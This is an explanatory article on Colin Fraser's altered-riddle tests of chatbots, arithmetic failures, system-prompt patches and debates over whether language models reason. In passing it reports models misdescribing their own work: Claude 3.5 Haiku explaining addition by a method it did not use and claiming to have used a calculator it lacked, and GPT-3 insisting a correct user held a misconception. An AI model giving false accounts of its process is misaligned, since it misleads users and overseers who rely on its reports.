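# Colin Fraser's altered-riddle tests of language models

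## What were the altered puzzles, and what did the models answer?

Colin Fraser is a data scientist who became known for giving chatbots familiar riddles with one detail changed. The change usually makes the answer obvious, but the chatbots often gave the answer to the original riddle. Fraser was working at Meta when he described the tests in May 2025 to Ben, who writes the newsletter *Cognitive Resonance*. He ran the tests as a sideline, posting screenshots of the results on X and writing longer essays on Medium about how language models work. He said the essay people bring up most is about ChatGPT as a fictional character. Another is about why language models make things up.

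The programs are language models, which predict text. A company collects an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and shows the model passages with the end cut off. The model predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts it to make the word that actually came next more likely. The trained model continues a text roughly the way similar texts tend to continue. This can produce falsehoods, insults or strange text, so the company trains the model further on sample answers that people have written and on people's ratings of answers. When somebody types in a riddle, the model treats it as another text to continue and builds the answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time. Fraser pointed out to Ben that no correct next word exists at this stage, whereas in training there was a hidden word to recover. Chance also affects the choice of each word, so the same riddle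 can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next.

### Monty Hall with transparent doors

One of Fraser's first altered riddles started from the Monty Hall problem, which Steve Selvin posed in a statistics journal in 1975 and Marilyn vos Savant made famous in a magazine column in 1990. A game show contestant faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, say door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it, say door 3, and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2. The question is whether switching is worthwhile.

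Most people think it makes no difference, since two doors remain and the car could be behind either. About 10,000 readers wrote to the magazine after vos Savant's column, and most of them thought her wrong. But she was right: switching wins two times in three. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, recommend a simple way to see it, which is to ask how likely the host's action would be for each possible position of the car. The puzzle intends some rules that it doesn't spell out. The car is equally likely to be behind any door, the host always opens a door that the contestant did not pick, there is always a goat behind it, and the host chooses at random if both of the other doors have goats. Then:

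- If the car is behind door 1, the host could open door 2 or door 3, so the chance of seeing door 3 open is 1/2.
- If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, so the chance is 1.
- If the car is behind door 3, the host cannot open it, so the chance is 0.

Each position started with a probability of 1/3. Multiplying gives 1/6 for door 1, 1/3 for door 2 and 0 for door 3. These add up to 1/2, and dividing each by 1/2 gives 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2.

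The answer depends on the rules. Fallis and Lewis also consider a host who opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to show a goat. The host's action then has a chance of 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so switching gains nothing. Even with closed doors, then, "always switch" is not a safe rule.

Fraser's change, much cruder than that one, was to make the doors transparent. The contestant sees the car and picks the door in front of it, and the host then opens another door to show a goat that was already visible. The chosen door has the car behind it with probability 1, both before and after the host opens the other door, so switching always loses.

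Fraser told Ben that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, almost always advised him to switch, though he was speaking from memory and gave no count of his tries. When he objected that the doors were transparent, it replied that this was "a common misconception" and that one should always switch. Much of the writing about the original puzzle corrects a common misconception, and GPT-3 gave that correction to Fraser even though he had made no mistake. He said that by May 2025 newer models very rarely got this version wrong. He was "quite sure" that OpenAI had started to train on these specific examples, though he was inferring this from outside the company.

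### One farmer, one sheep

River-crossing puzzles go back at least to the ninth century. In the best-known one, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one of the three. Whenever the farmer is away, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings:

1. Take the goat over.
2. Return alone.
3. Take the wolf over.
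4. Bring the goat back.
5. Take the cabbage over.
6. Return alone.
7. Take the goat over.

The answer is seven crossings rather than five because the farmer has to bring the goat back in step 4. Five crossings would be enough to ferry three things one at a time, but only if the farmer came back empty-handed both times. The goat has to go first, because any other choice leaves something to be eaten on the near bank. Whatever goes second would then be left alone with the goat on the far bank, so the farmer has to take the goat back, which adds another round trip.

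In the puzzle with one farmer, one sheep and one boat, the farmer and the sheep can cross together, so the answer is one crossing. On 20 June 2024 Fraser posted a screenshot on X and wrote that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, "still can't solve the impossible one farmer one sheep one boat problem". DailyAI (2024), a news site that reprinted the post, identified the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and called it the leading model at the time. The site thought it a little disingenuous for Fraser, who worked at Meta, to leave out Meta's own model, so it asked Meta AI the same question. Meta AI's answer was also completely wrong, and it described the question as a "classic puzzle".

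Two days after Fraser's post, Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France, turned the failure into a contest. His prompt gives a farmer two chickens and a boat with room for one person and two animals, and asks for the minimum number of crossings. The answer is again one, but ChatGPT answered five. Gowers defined a model's "crapness ratio" as its answer divided by the correct answer, which gave ChatGPT a 5, and invited others to find a higher one. FavTutor collected some of the replies, including a 3 from Claude 3.5. That is the lowest ratio a sensible wrong answer can give, because the farmer has to finish on the far bank and so must cross an odd number of times. FavTutor also tried the question on GPT-4o mini, which got it wrong, and the larger GPT-4o, which got it right.

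The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes a version by the economist Alex Tabarrok in which the farmer does not need to cross the river at all. The correct number of crossings is zero, but GPT-4o proposed nine, two more than the medieval puzzle takes, and left chickens alone with wolves along the way. Gowers's ratio is undefined for this version because it would mean dividing by zero.

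People soon found prompts that worked. One user reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the chicken problem on the first try when "animals" replaced "chickens". Another, also quoted by FavTutor, pasted the question five times into a single prompt and counted 15 right answers in 15 tries. DailyAI reported that on 21 June a user got a correct answer after dropping the word "trips", asking for the fastest way across, and having the model work step by step. None of these changes supplied a missing fact, and replacing "chickens" with "animals" leaves the problem the same. It therefore seems more likely that something in the familiar wording triggered the wrong answer than that the question was too difficult for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

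### The surgeon who is the father

In the surgeon riddle, which needs no arithmetic or planning, a father and his son are in a car accident, and the father dies. The son goes to the emergency room, where the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's own son. The solver has to explain how this is possible. The standard answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

Most people miss the riddle's intended answer. Morehouse, Kurdi and colleagues (2022), in *When a stereotype dumbfounds*, say the riddle reached American homes through a 1972 episode of the sitcom *All in the Family*. When they put it to a nationally representative sample of Americans, 82% did not think of the mother. In a pilot study, some people suggested instead that the dead "father" was a priest, or that a kidnapper had raised the boy as his own. Morehouse and colleagues accept that the surgeon could also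 be the boy's stepfather or the dead man's husband. In their online experiment, replacing "son" with "child" more than doubled the share of people who thought of the mother.

The altered riddle states that the surgeon is the boy's father, which leaves nothing to solve. The original stumps most people who have never heard it, but it is presumably easier for language models because the solution appears many times in their training text. Anyone reading the altered version should find it easy, but the models kept getting it wrong. In a May 2025 interview with Ben, Fraser singled it out as the example that models still got wrong after the fixes: "For some reason they can't iron that one out." He described the riddle only loosely and did not give the wording he used.

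The prompt engineer Riley Goodside, not Fraser, wrote one precise wording that did circulate. It opens with "The emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father", who refuses to operate because the boy is his son, and ends with the question of how this is possible. Goodside's version leaves out the accident and the man who died in it. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) tried it on the newly released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and Claude answered that the boy must have two fathers.

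Answering that the boy has two fathers is a stranger mistake than answering "mother". Two fathers would solve the original riddle, in which one father is dead and someone else claims the boy as a son. Goodside's prompt has only one father, and he is the surgeon. The answer fits the surgeon's sex, so the model had not simply ignored the change, but it also accounts for a dead father who isn't in the prompt.

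Anthropic had already tried to prevent such errors. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation with its chatbot, and the one for Claude 3.7, from February 2025, included a rule about classic puzzles. Claude was first to quote every constraint in the user's message word for word, to check that the puzzle wasn't a new variant. The system prompt for Claude 4 left this rule out, and Willison wondered whether the new models could manage without it. Sonnet 4 wrongly gave the two-fathers answer to this riddle both in the ordinary chatbot and through the developer interface, where no system prompt applies. When he put the rule back in, Sonnet 4 still got the riddle wrong until he had prodded it several more times.

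### After the riddles

When Ben asked whether the models were getting harder to outwit, Fraser replied, "Well, I'm running out of riddles." He had found another sort of task that gave them trouble, in which a model has to get many separate things right at once. His example used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Fraser asked it to find the most recent game of each of the 30 teams in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, and to list each team's starting line-up, along with a few other details such as who had the most rebounds. It was right for about nine of the 30 teams. In one place it explained that a player was "on loan" to the New York Knicks from the Toronto Raptors, although NBA teams do not lend each other players. (Fraser first remembered the player as OG Anunoby. He checked afterwards, and it was RJ Barrett, whom the Knicks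 had in fact traded to Toronto for Anunoby.)

A tool could name most players correctly and still get only nine of 30 basketball line-ups right, the score of the report Fraser called useless. Each line-up has five players. If the tool gets each name right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which is roughly ten teams in 30. Unlike the riddles, which show a model giving a famous answer to the wrong question, the line-ups have no famous answer, and a modest rate of ordinary errors is enough to make most of them wrong.

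## Why does Fraser think the failures show pattern matching?

Fraser expected the transparent doors to fool GPT-3 before he tried them. He explained to Ben that the internet is full of discussions of why a contestant should always switch, and he thought a language model would produce something like the average of them, even when switching was plainly a bad idea. GPT-3 did what he expected. Because he predicted the wrong answer in advance, the result supports his explanation more than it would if he had come up with the explanation afterwards.

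Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. People have written down the original puzzle and its answer many times in much the same words. Training therefore makes the usual answer very likely to follow those words.
2. A small change to the puzzle can change the right answer while leaving most of the words alone.
3. A system that worked from the stated facts would change its answer too.
4. The models often give the old answer, so on those occasions they were matching the question to earlier text.

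Fraser needs an altered puzzle because a model could get the original right either by reasoning or by remembering. Morehouse and colleagues had the same difficulty with people. In their first study of the surgeon riddle, they set aside the 226 of their 606 participants who had heard it before, because they couldn't tell whether those people had worked out the answer, "mother," or learned it. About 95% of those who remembered the solution gave it.

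The fourth step depends on which wrong answers the models give. A model that was just bad at puzzles should make many different mistakes, but these models tend to give the answer that would be correct for the original riddle. Fair Observer's *Where Is the AGI in LLMs if They Cannot Cross the River?* (2025), which was written by people promoting their own logic engine, describes a test of this with a new puzzle. The puzzle starts from a river crossing with a tiger, a goat and a bale of hay. It adds a bucket of meat, which the tiger will eat, and a rule that the hay and the meat protect each other when they are together. The man can now take the goat, the meat, the hay and the tiger across in that order, and never has to bring anything back.

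In 12 of 13 sessions, GPT-4o gave reportedly the same nine steps, failing in ten of those sessions and succeeding in two. The steps can't have been quite identical, since the same moves under the same rules would always work or always fail. But both the successes and the failures included an unnecessary swap of the goat and the tiger, a move the original puzzle requires, so even a correct answer can come from following the original puzzle's pattern.

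### A text with no right ending

Fraser also has a wider view of what chatbots do, which he set out in an essay on hallucinations (false statements that a chatbot makes up) and summarized for Ben. He compares a language model with a program that detects birds in photographs. The bird detector does the same job in use as in training, because a new photograph either has a bird in it or doesn't. A language model's job changes. In training it predicts a hidden word in an existing text, but no hidden word follows a user's "hello", so the model has to make up the continuation.

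On this view, a model does the same thing when it gets a fact right as when it invents one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote something similar about large language models (LLMs) in a post that Willison (2023) reproduced: "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do". Fraser's best-known essay treats ChatGPT as a fictional character. Schmidt (2023) made the same comparison in *You've never talked to a language model*, describing the model as the author of the chatbot's lines and the chatbot as no more a real person than Hamlet is. If that's right, GPT-3's reply to Fraser about "a common misconception" was the sort of line that an expert on the Monty Hall problem usually says.

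But an answer can be right or wrong even when there is no correct next word. Any wording that says the farmer needs one crossing is right, and any wording that says "five" is wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows that any language model can also be used as a classifier that sorts texts into valid ones and errors. It proves that the model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. This makes a chatbot more like the bird detector than Fraser suggests.

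Evidence from inside a model also suggests that recalling and inventing differ. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, by building an imitation of it that is easier to interpret. Some of its components, called "features", respond to recognizable things, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. The researchers traced which features affected which, then checked the results by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model.

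Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features, active by default, that push the model to say it can't answer. Features for familiar names suppress them. The model said that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declined to name a sport for the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers switched on the features for familiar names, it gave Batkin a seemingly random sport. The mechanism can also fail without intervention. When asked for a paper by Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write, apparently because his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples are ones that worked.

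### Was it adding?

Fraser's other main example is long addition. He told Ben that even the best chatbots start getting sums wrong at around 40 digits. A child who knows how to add can do a 40-digit sum, given enough time, so if a model gets it wrong, "that means it wasn't adding". *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) makes the same inference more cautiously. A model that can add arbitrary numbers is probably running something like the school method internally, whereas systematic errors could point to shortcuts or memorized examples.

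But children who know how to add also forget to carry. What matters is the kind of mistake, and Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, sorted the mistakes of several leading models from 2025. They generated 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. All the models got worse as the numbers grew, though one that could run computer code did much better. Two kinds of slip accounted for most of the errors:

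- **Misalignment:** the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a few places.
- **Close carries:** the model carries a 1 from a column that comes to 9, or fails to carry from one that comes to 10.

Together these explained 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. An answer counted as a misalignment only if at least its first six digits matched the sum of the shifted numbers, which would happen with a random answer about 0.002% of the time. It's hard to see how a model could produce that sum without adding the shifted numbers.

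The carry slips also show how a model that is decent at addition can fail at long sums. About a fifth of columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 40-digit sum has around eight such columns. If a model handles each one correctly 98% of the time and the slips are independent, as Bie and colleagues found they roughly were, it gets all eight right with probability 0.98⁸, or about 0.85. It therefore fails on about 15% of such sums from carrying alone.

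A newer model makes a similar mistake when counting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash miscounted long lists 47 times in one set of trials, and 32 of those answers were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was usually right. A model that was guessing would be unlikely to miss by exactly 100 so often, so it probably counted and made a mistake along the way.

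Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue more generally that failures on long repetitive tasks come from small errors piling up. In some tests they gave the models an explicit method to follow, and accuracy still fell with length along the curve their theory predicts. (Independent errors fit their data badly, so the 15% above is only a rough figure.) The only complete exception to their curve was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fitted once they forced the model to work digit by digit, and they suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. This supports Fraser a little, since somebody who knows how to add doesn't need a new method for longer numbers.

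Bie and colleagues don't think the models add well, either. They describe the models' strategies as error-prone, and some of the errors are unlike a child's. GPT-5, for example, does better when the number of digits is a multiple of three, apparently because it receives long numbers in three-digit chunks and has trouble with a leftover chunk of one or two digits.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates that the answer is near 92. Another computes the exact last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gives 95. The model has memorized the table of one-digit sums, as most people have, but it doesn't seem to have memorized this sum. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active when the model predicted times in a table of astronomical measurements and when it worked out the year of a journal volume. No school teaches this method,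 but it would be strange to say the model isn't adding.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes another partial method. A model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to anticipate carries, and it does this by looking one column ahead. In 257 + 146, the first digit of the answer depends on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. The units carry here, giving 403, but they don't in 257 + 141, which gives 398. A model that looks only one column ahead can't distinguish these cases. This is also the kind of column where Bie and colleagues found the close-carry slips.

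So a wrong 40-digit sum is weak evidence that a model wasn't adding. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) has an arithmetic test much closer to the altered riddles. Some of its sums carry a 1 across every digit, and three versions of a model, from different stages of training, got 96.8% to 100% of these right. Other sums resemble these, as an altered riddle resembles the original, but their digits only suggest a long chain of carrying. The same versions got only 65.6% to 73.8% of those right.

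### Reasoning that goes in circles

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, ought to be harder to mislead with familiar wording. Fraser told Ben that they were clearly better than earlier models at certain tasks, but that he couldn't tell what the "reasoning" contributed. He had watched DeepSeek's model, which displays its steps in full, reach the right answer quickly, express doubt about it, try a wrong one and repeat the cycle. It got simple problems with numbers ending in .9 and .11 wrong about half the time, and sometimes defended the wrong answer with mathematical rules that don't exist.

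Fraser suspected "a bit of cargo cult stuff" in reasoning models. The phrase comes from stories of Pacific islanders who built imitation airstrips in the hope that cargo planes would return. He thought a person's inner monologue may be a by-product of some process that doesn't happen in words. If so, a model could imitate the monologue without the process. He found this persuasive because reasoning models treat easy problems the same way as hard ones, which he would never do. He offered this as an instinct, and said he didn't think anyone knew exactly.

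The written steps do help with arithmetic. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares the same models with little reasoning and with as much as possible. With more reasoning, GPT-5 went from 76.6% to 98.4% on addition and from 14.2% to 97.8% on multiplication. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained much less on multiplication, going from 20.6% to 42.2%. The cargo-cult comparison implies that the steps don't improve results, so it can't be right about GPT-5's multiplication.

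Fraser's suspicion has more support when it comes to whether the words describe what the model is doing. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People explain addition that way, but the researchers saw a different process inside the model. The model also claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, to find the cosine of 23423. Yet when it had to take the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the internal ones. Haiku isn't a reasoning model like DeepSeek's, but these cases suggest that written reasoning only sometimes reflects what a model is doing.

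### Can't reason, or didn't?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's director of AI research, drew a much stronger conclusion than Fraser. The Decoder's article on other people's river puzzles quotes him as saying that language models lack common sense, don't understand the world and have "no ability to plan (and reason)". Fraser's argument is about how models arrived at particular answers, and his general claim was only that they "are not good at coming up with the new answer" when a familiar problem changes. In the interview, Ben went further than Fraser, suggesting that consistent failure at something like long addition might show that models aren't intelligent in the way people are.

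Failed riddles can't establish LeCun's claim, because a system that can reason may still not do so on a given try. One clear case of reasoning would refute it, and Lindsey and colleagues found a good candidate. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so the answer depended on the intermediate step. They also found signs of planning in about half the poems they examined, where the model had candidate rhymes ready before it began the line.

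Fraser's argument doesn't depend on LeCun's claim, though. In the Dallas example, a shortcut straight to the answer was active alongside the two-step route. If that is common, very familiar wording might strengthen the shortcut enough that the model gives a memorized answer even though it can reason. This would also explain why one user got a right answer to the chicken problem just by writing "animals" instead. Lindsey and colleagues didn't trace a riddle, so this is only a plausible guess.

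### How many animals did Moses take on the ark?

People give memorized answers to altered questions too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, gave 98 students 40 trivia questions, half of them distorted by a wrong name or term. The students knew that some questions might be unanswerable, and "can't say" was always an option. On average, they still gave the answer that fit the original question for 9.74 of the 20 distorted questions (49%), and chose "can't say" for 7.88. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced these errors only slightly.

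Ignorance may explain some of the 49%, since only 69.7% of answers were right when the researchers asked a separate group for the correct names and terms. But the illusion is well established, and one explanation, the partial-matching hypothesis, is a lot like Fraser's account of language models. The hypothesis is that people compare only parts of a question with what they remember and answer if enough parts fit, but nobody concludes from this that people can't reason.

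This seems to me a good reply to LeCun, but it doesn't answer Fraser's main claim, because it accepts that the answer came from pattern matching and adds that people do the same. The likeness also has limits. The illusion depends on the wrong name being close to the right one, and in the first study, by Erickson and Mattson, it disappeared when the name was Nixon. Making the doors transparent seems closer to using Nixon's name than Moses's, since it removes the whole point of the problem. GPT-3 also kept to its answer after Fraser pointed out the change, and it is hard to imagine a person doing that after being told it was Noah. A fair comparison would give the altered riddles to people who know the originals.

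### Perhaps the model thought it was a typo

When users mistype a question, a helpful chatbot should often answer the one they meant to ask. Someone who writes that the surgeon is the boy's father may have misstated the riddle, in which case "the mother" is the answer they want.

Psychologists have also considered whether people in the Moses illusion notice the wrong name and politely ignore it. Speckmann and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which Reder and Kusbit tested this by telling some participants to answer literally and others to overlook small inconsistencies. If people normally notice the error and ignore it, answering literally should be easier, because it saves them a step. But overlooking the errors was easier, which suggests that people mostly don't notice them.

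The details of the models' failures count against the typo explanation. Fraser told GPT-3 outright that the doors were transparent. Goodside's prompt calls the surgeon "emphatically male", which nobody types by accident, and correcting a typo wouldn't produce Claude's answer of two fathers. A model that spotted a likely mistake could also say so before answering. The explanation is more plausible for a bare version of the surgeon riddle, where one careless word could have turned the original into the altered one.

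## How much does a screenshot of a wrong answer prove?

Much of Fraser's evidence reached people as screenshots on X, and he told Ben that many people's first reaction was to call them fake. He said they weren't ("I'm not in the business of doing that") and that anyone could check by typing in the same riddle. He found it interesting that people thought a doctored picture was more likely than a chatbot getting the answer wrong. Ben had also seen someone try to shame Fraser for undermining trust in AI. Fraser replied that AI gets plenty of positive coverage.

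DailyAI also got a wrong answer when it put Fraser's sheep question to Meta AI, and Willison got one from Claude with Goodside's surgeon riddle. These results don't prove that any particular screenshot is real, but people have little reason to fake wrong answers when real ones are so easy to get.

A genuine screenshot can still mislead. It may leave out an earlier message in which the user asked for a silly answer, and it often doesn't show the settings. Willison published a full transcript under his username, simonw (2025), with the exact model, the whole prompt and the input length, 41 tokens (words or pieces of words). The riddle takes up most of those tokens, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. A transcript is as easy to fake as a screenshot, but it gives other people what they need to repeat the test.

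### "It worked when I did it"

When Fraser posted a wrong answer, people would reply with screenshots of the same riddle answered correctly. He responded, "You see why that's bad, right?" He questioned how useful the tool could be if the same question could get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next, and the user couldn't tell in advance which it would be.

Both sides can be telling the truth. Suppose a model gets a riddle wrong 30% of the time, and someone tries it in five separate conversations:

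- The chance that all five answers are right is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the chance of at least one wrong answer is 83%.
- The chance that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, so the chance of at least one right answer is 99.8%.

After five tries, then, most people would have screenshots of both right and wrong answers. Each screenshot shows only that the model can give that answer.

A screenshot of a wrong answer doesn't show how often the model fails, because readers don't know how many other tries the poster made. Suppose someone tries up to 20 times and posts the first failure. If the model fails 90% of the time, they are practically certain to get a screenshot. If it fails 30% of the time, the chance is still 99.9%, and at 5% it is 64%. A screenshot of someone's only try would be more informative, but readers on X can't distinguish it from one that took many tries.

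Counting every try solves this problem, but getting a precise figure takes many tries. Six failures in 20 tries fit a true failure rate of anywhere from roughly 15% to 52% (a 95% confidence interval). With 30 failures in 100 tries, the range narrows to between 22% and 40%. The user who pasted the chicken puzzle five times into one prompt got 15 right answers in 15 tries, but even that doesn't rule out a failure rate of almost 20%.

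Fraser's complaint about usefulness is strongest when the user can't check the answer. The user could ask five times and take the majority answer. If the model fails 30% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% from asking once. But if it fails 70% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, compared with 30% from asking once. If the wrong answers all differed, the right one could still be the most common, but with altered riddles they tend to be the same memorized answer. So the user would already need to know that the model is usually right before relying on the majority.

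### Changing the words

Another common reply was that the person had asked the question badly. The reply on X from 21 June 2024, which DailyAI reprinted, blamed the word "trips" for bringing back the solutions to many similar puzzles. DailyAI concluded that the model solves the puzzle without that word. But the user had also made two other changes, including asking for steps, so any of the three could have been responsible, or none of them. A model that fails 30% of the time will get the next try right 70% of the time even if the user's changes have no effect.

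A commenter in a 2023 online discussion reported a cleaner comparison, using a Monty Hall puzzle in which the contestant knows that the car is always behind door 1 and picks door 1. The commenter said that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat always got this wrong. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 still called it the Monty Hall problem, but it pointed out that the car is placed at random in the original puzzle and not in this one, and it advised against switching. The instruction to think step by step was the only change the commenter reported, and it didn't hint at the answer. The commenter thought people behave much the same way, matching patterns without paying close attention until something, such as an exam room, makes them concentrate.

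If a small change of wording reliably produces the right answer, the model was able to find it all along. That counts against LeCun's claim that language models can't reason. It also supports Fraser's explanation of the wrong answers, because a system working from the facts of the puzzle wouldn't depend so much on the phrasing. But the possibility of rewording doesn't make the chatbot much more dependable for ordinary users. The people who found better wordings already knew the answer and could stop when they saw it, while someone with a real question has no way to know that "trips" is the word to avoid.

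Asking a model to think in steps doesn't always help, either. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a test his collaborator Ernest Davis ran in June 2022, when "Let's think step by step" was a newly fashionable prompt. Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and added the phrase. GPT-3 answered that it would take a few hours to bury the cow and nine months for a new one to be born, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

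### Did the companies patch the riddles?

Fraser may have been sure that OpenAI trained its newer models on the transparent-doors riddle, but he hadn't proved it. He suspected that the company was "just whack-a-moling these obvious examples", meaning that it fixed each failure as it became well known and left the general weakness alone. His main evidence was that newer models rarely got the riddle wrong, but that would also happen if the models had improved generally.

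The better clue is that the models kept failing the surgeon riddle, which is just as easy for people. General improvement might have been expected to fix both riddles, but the surgeon riddle could be harder for language models for some unrelated reason. A company could also patch a riddle by accident, since models learn from internet text, including posts that make fun of earlier models. OpenAI could search its training data for the riddle, but outsiders can't.

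Anthropic tried to fix this with a rule about classic puzzles in Claude's system prompt. Willison found the rule in the February 2025 prompt, but the dated versions in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Sonnet 3.5* show that it is older. The versions of 12 July and 9 September 2024 told Claude to work through logic problems step by step but had no such rule. Anthropic added one on 22 October 2024, four months after Fraser's sheep post. When shown a familiar puzzle, Claude was to write out the constraints and support each with a quotation from the user's message. Anthropic explained in the prompt that Claude can "accidentally overlook minor changes to well-known puzzles", but did not mention Fraser or any particular riddle there.

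This is a different kind of patch from the one Fraser suspected. Training on the transparent-doors puzzle might fix only that puzzle, whereas a rule about reading the question could help with any altered puzzle. The rule also makes screenshots harder to compare. The developer interface bypasses the system prompt, so two people could test the same model while the rule was in force, one with the rule and one without it.

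On 25 May 2025, Willison ran Goodside's version of the surgeon riddle twice on Claude Sonnet 4. The two runs show the rule's effect on that one riddle.

Without the rule, Claude noted that this version specified a male surgeon but favored the explanation that the boy had two fathers. It described the other father as "the man who died in the crash", though the prompt mentions no crash or dead man. When Willison asked why the surgeon couldn't just be the boy's dad, Claude immediately agreed and wrote that it had been trying to solve a puzzle that wasn't there.

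In a second transcript from simonw (2025), with the rule in place, Claude copied out the whole riddle, called the change "an important modification" and described the traditional solution. It then answered that the boy had two fathers. When Willison said there was a fourth possibility, Claude proposed that the surgeon was the grandfather. When he said it was missing the most obvious answer, it proposed that there were two different boys. It gave the obvious answer only after Willison told it to think step by step.

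Willison's two runs don't show that the rule made Claude worse, even though Claude needed three prods with it and only one without. The single prod contained the answer, while the three were only hints, and one run of each can't show a difference in failure rates. The run with the rule does show that spotting the change wasn't enough. Claude confirmed that it had a new variant, which was the rule's purpose, and then looked for a clever solution anyway. The October 2024 wording might have worked better, since Claude could not have found a quotation to support a second father, but Willison tested only the later version.

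Anthropic had dropped the rule from the Claude 4 prompt by then. Drew Breunig (2025), who writes about system prompts, calls such instructions "hot-fixes", which cover for a fault until the company can fix it in the next model's training. None of the hot-fixes he had identified in the Claude 3.7 prompt appeared in Claude 4's, so he inferred that training had almost certainly replaced them. To check, he asked Claude how many Rs are in "strawberry", and it now answered correctly. Willison got the same result, but his runs of the surgeon riddle suggest that training hadn't fixed the problem with altered riddles.

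The puzzle rule doesn't seem to have come back. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, as of October 2025, has no such rule for Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) covers the changes between two later models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and lists none about puzzles. Willison also found that Anthropic doesn't publish all of the prompt, so an unpublished puzzle rule remains possible. Anthropic still uses other hot-fixes. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) gives the example of a new instruction not to say "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward".

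### Progress or moved goalposts?

Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander had been arguing since 2022, using other examples, about what it means when a new model succeeds where an older one failed. In *My Bet*, Alexander describes a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model and a critic, usually Marcus, shows it failing at something trivial that supposedly requires true intelligence. A bigger model then succeeds at that task, and the critics find a slightly harder one. Fraser's move from riddles to basketball line-ups looks a little like this, although he had never said that solving the riddles would prove intelligence.

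Alexander took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in Marcus's tests and tried them on a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked it. He also tried a similar example for each, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and concluded that it hadn't. He scored the newer version 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed.

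Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly. He denied that the general problems had gone away, and said he was still using the standard he and Davis had set in a 2019 book. He also noted that OpenAI kept its training data secret and might have added specific examples to it. Davis pointed out that Alexander's method of retesting only the old failures can't reveal new ones.

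Retesting only the prompts a model failed can make it seem to have improved when it hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 40 prompts right. It fails about 20 of them. If someone retests those 20 on the same model, it will get about 10 right, as though half the failures had been fixed. Retesting the other 20 would turn up about 10 new failures. When Davis ran the full set of questions from an article he and Marcus had written about GPT-3, he found a much smaller improvement, and some answers had got worse.

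In his second reply, Alexander turned down a bet that Marcus and Davis could find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day, because he agreed that they could. He argued that failures which shrink with every model are poor evidence of a dead end. If GPT-2 could solve 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40%, he saw no reason to be sure that a later model wouldn't reach 100%. Marcus agreed with him on much of what the models would do, but thought larger models were only matching patterns in more text.

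They returned to the argument in July 2025, this time about image generation. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander reports on a $100 bet he made with a reader in June 2022. It covered five image prompts, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. He would win if, by June 2025, a model got at least three of them right, with ten tries at each. The terms were generous, since a model that gets a prompt right only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries. But GPT-4o got all five right on the first try.

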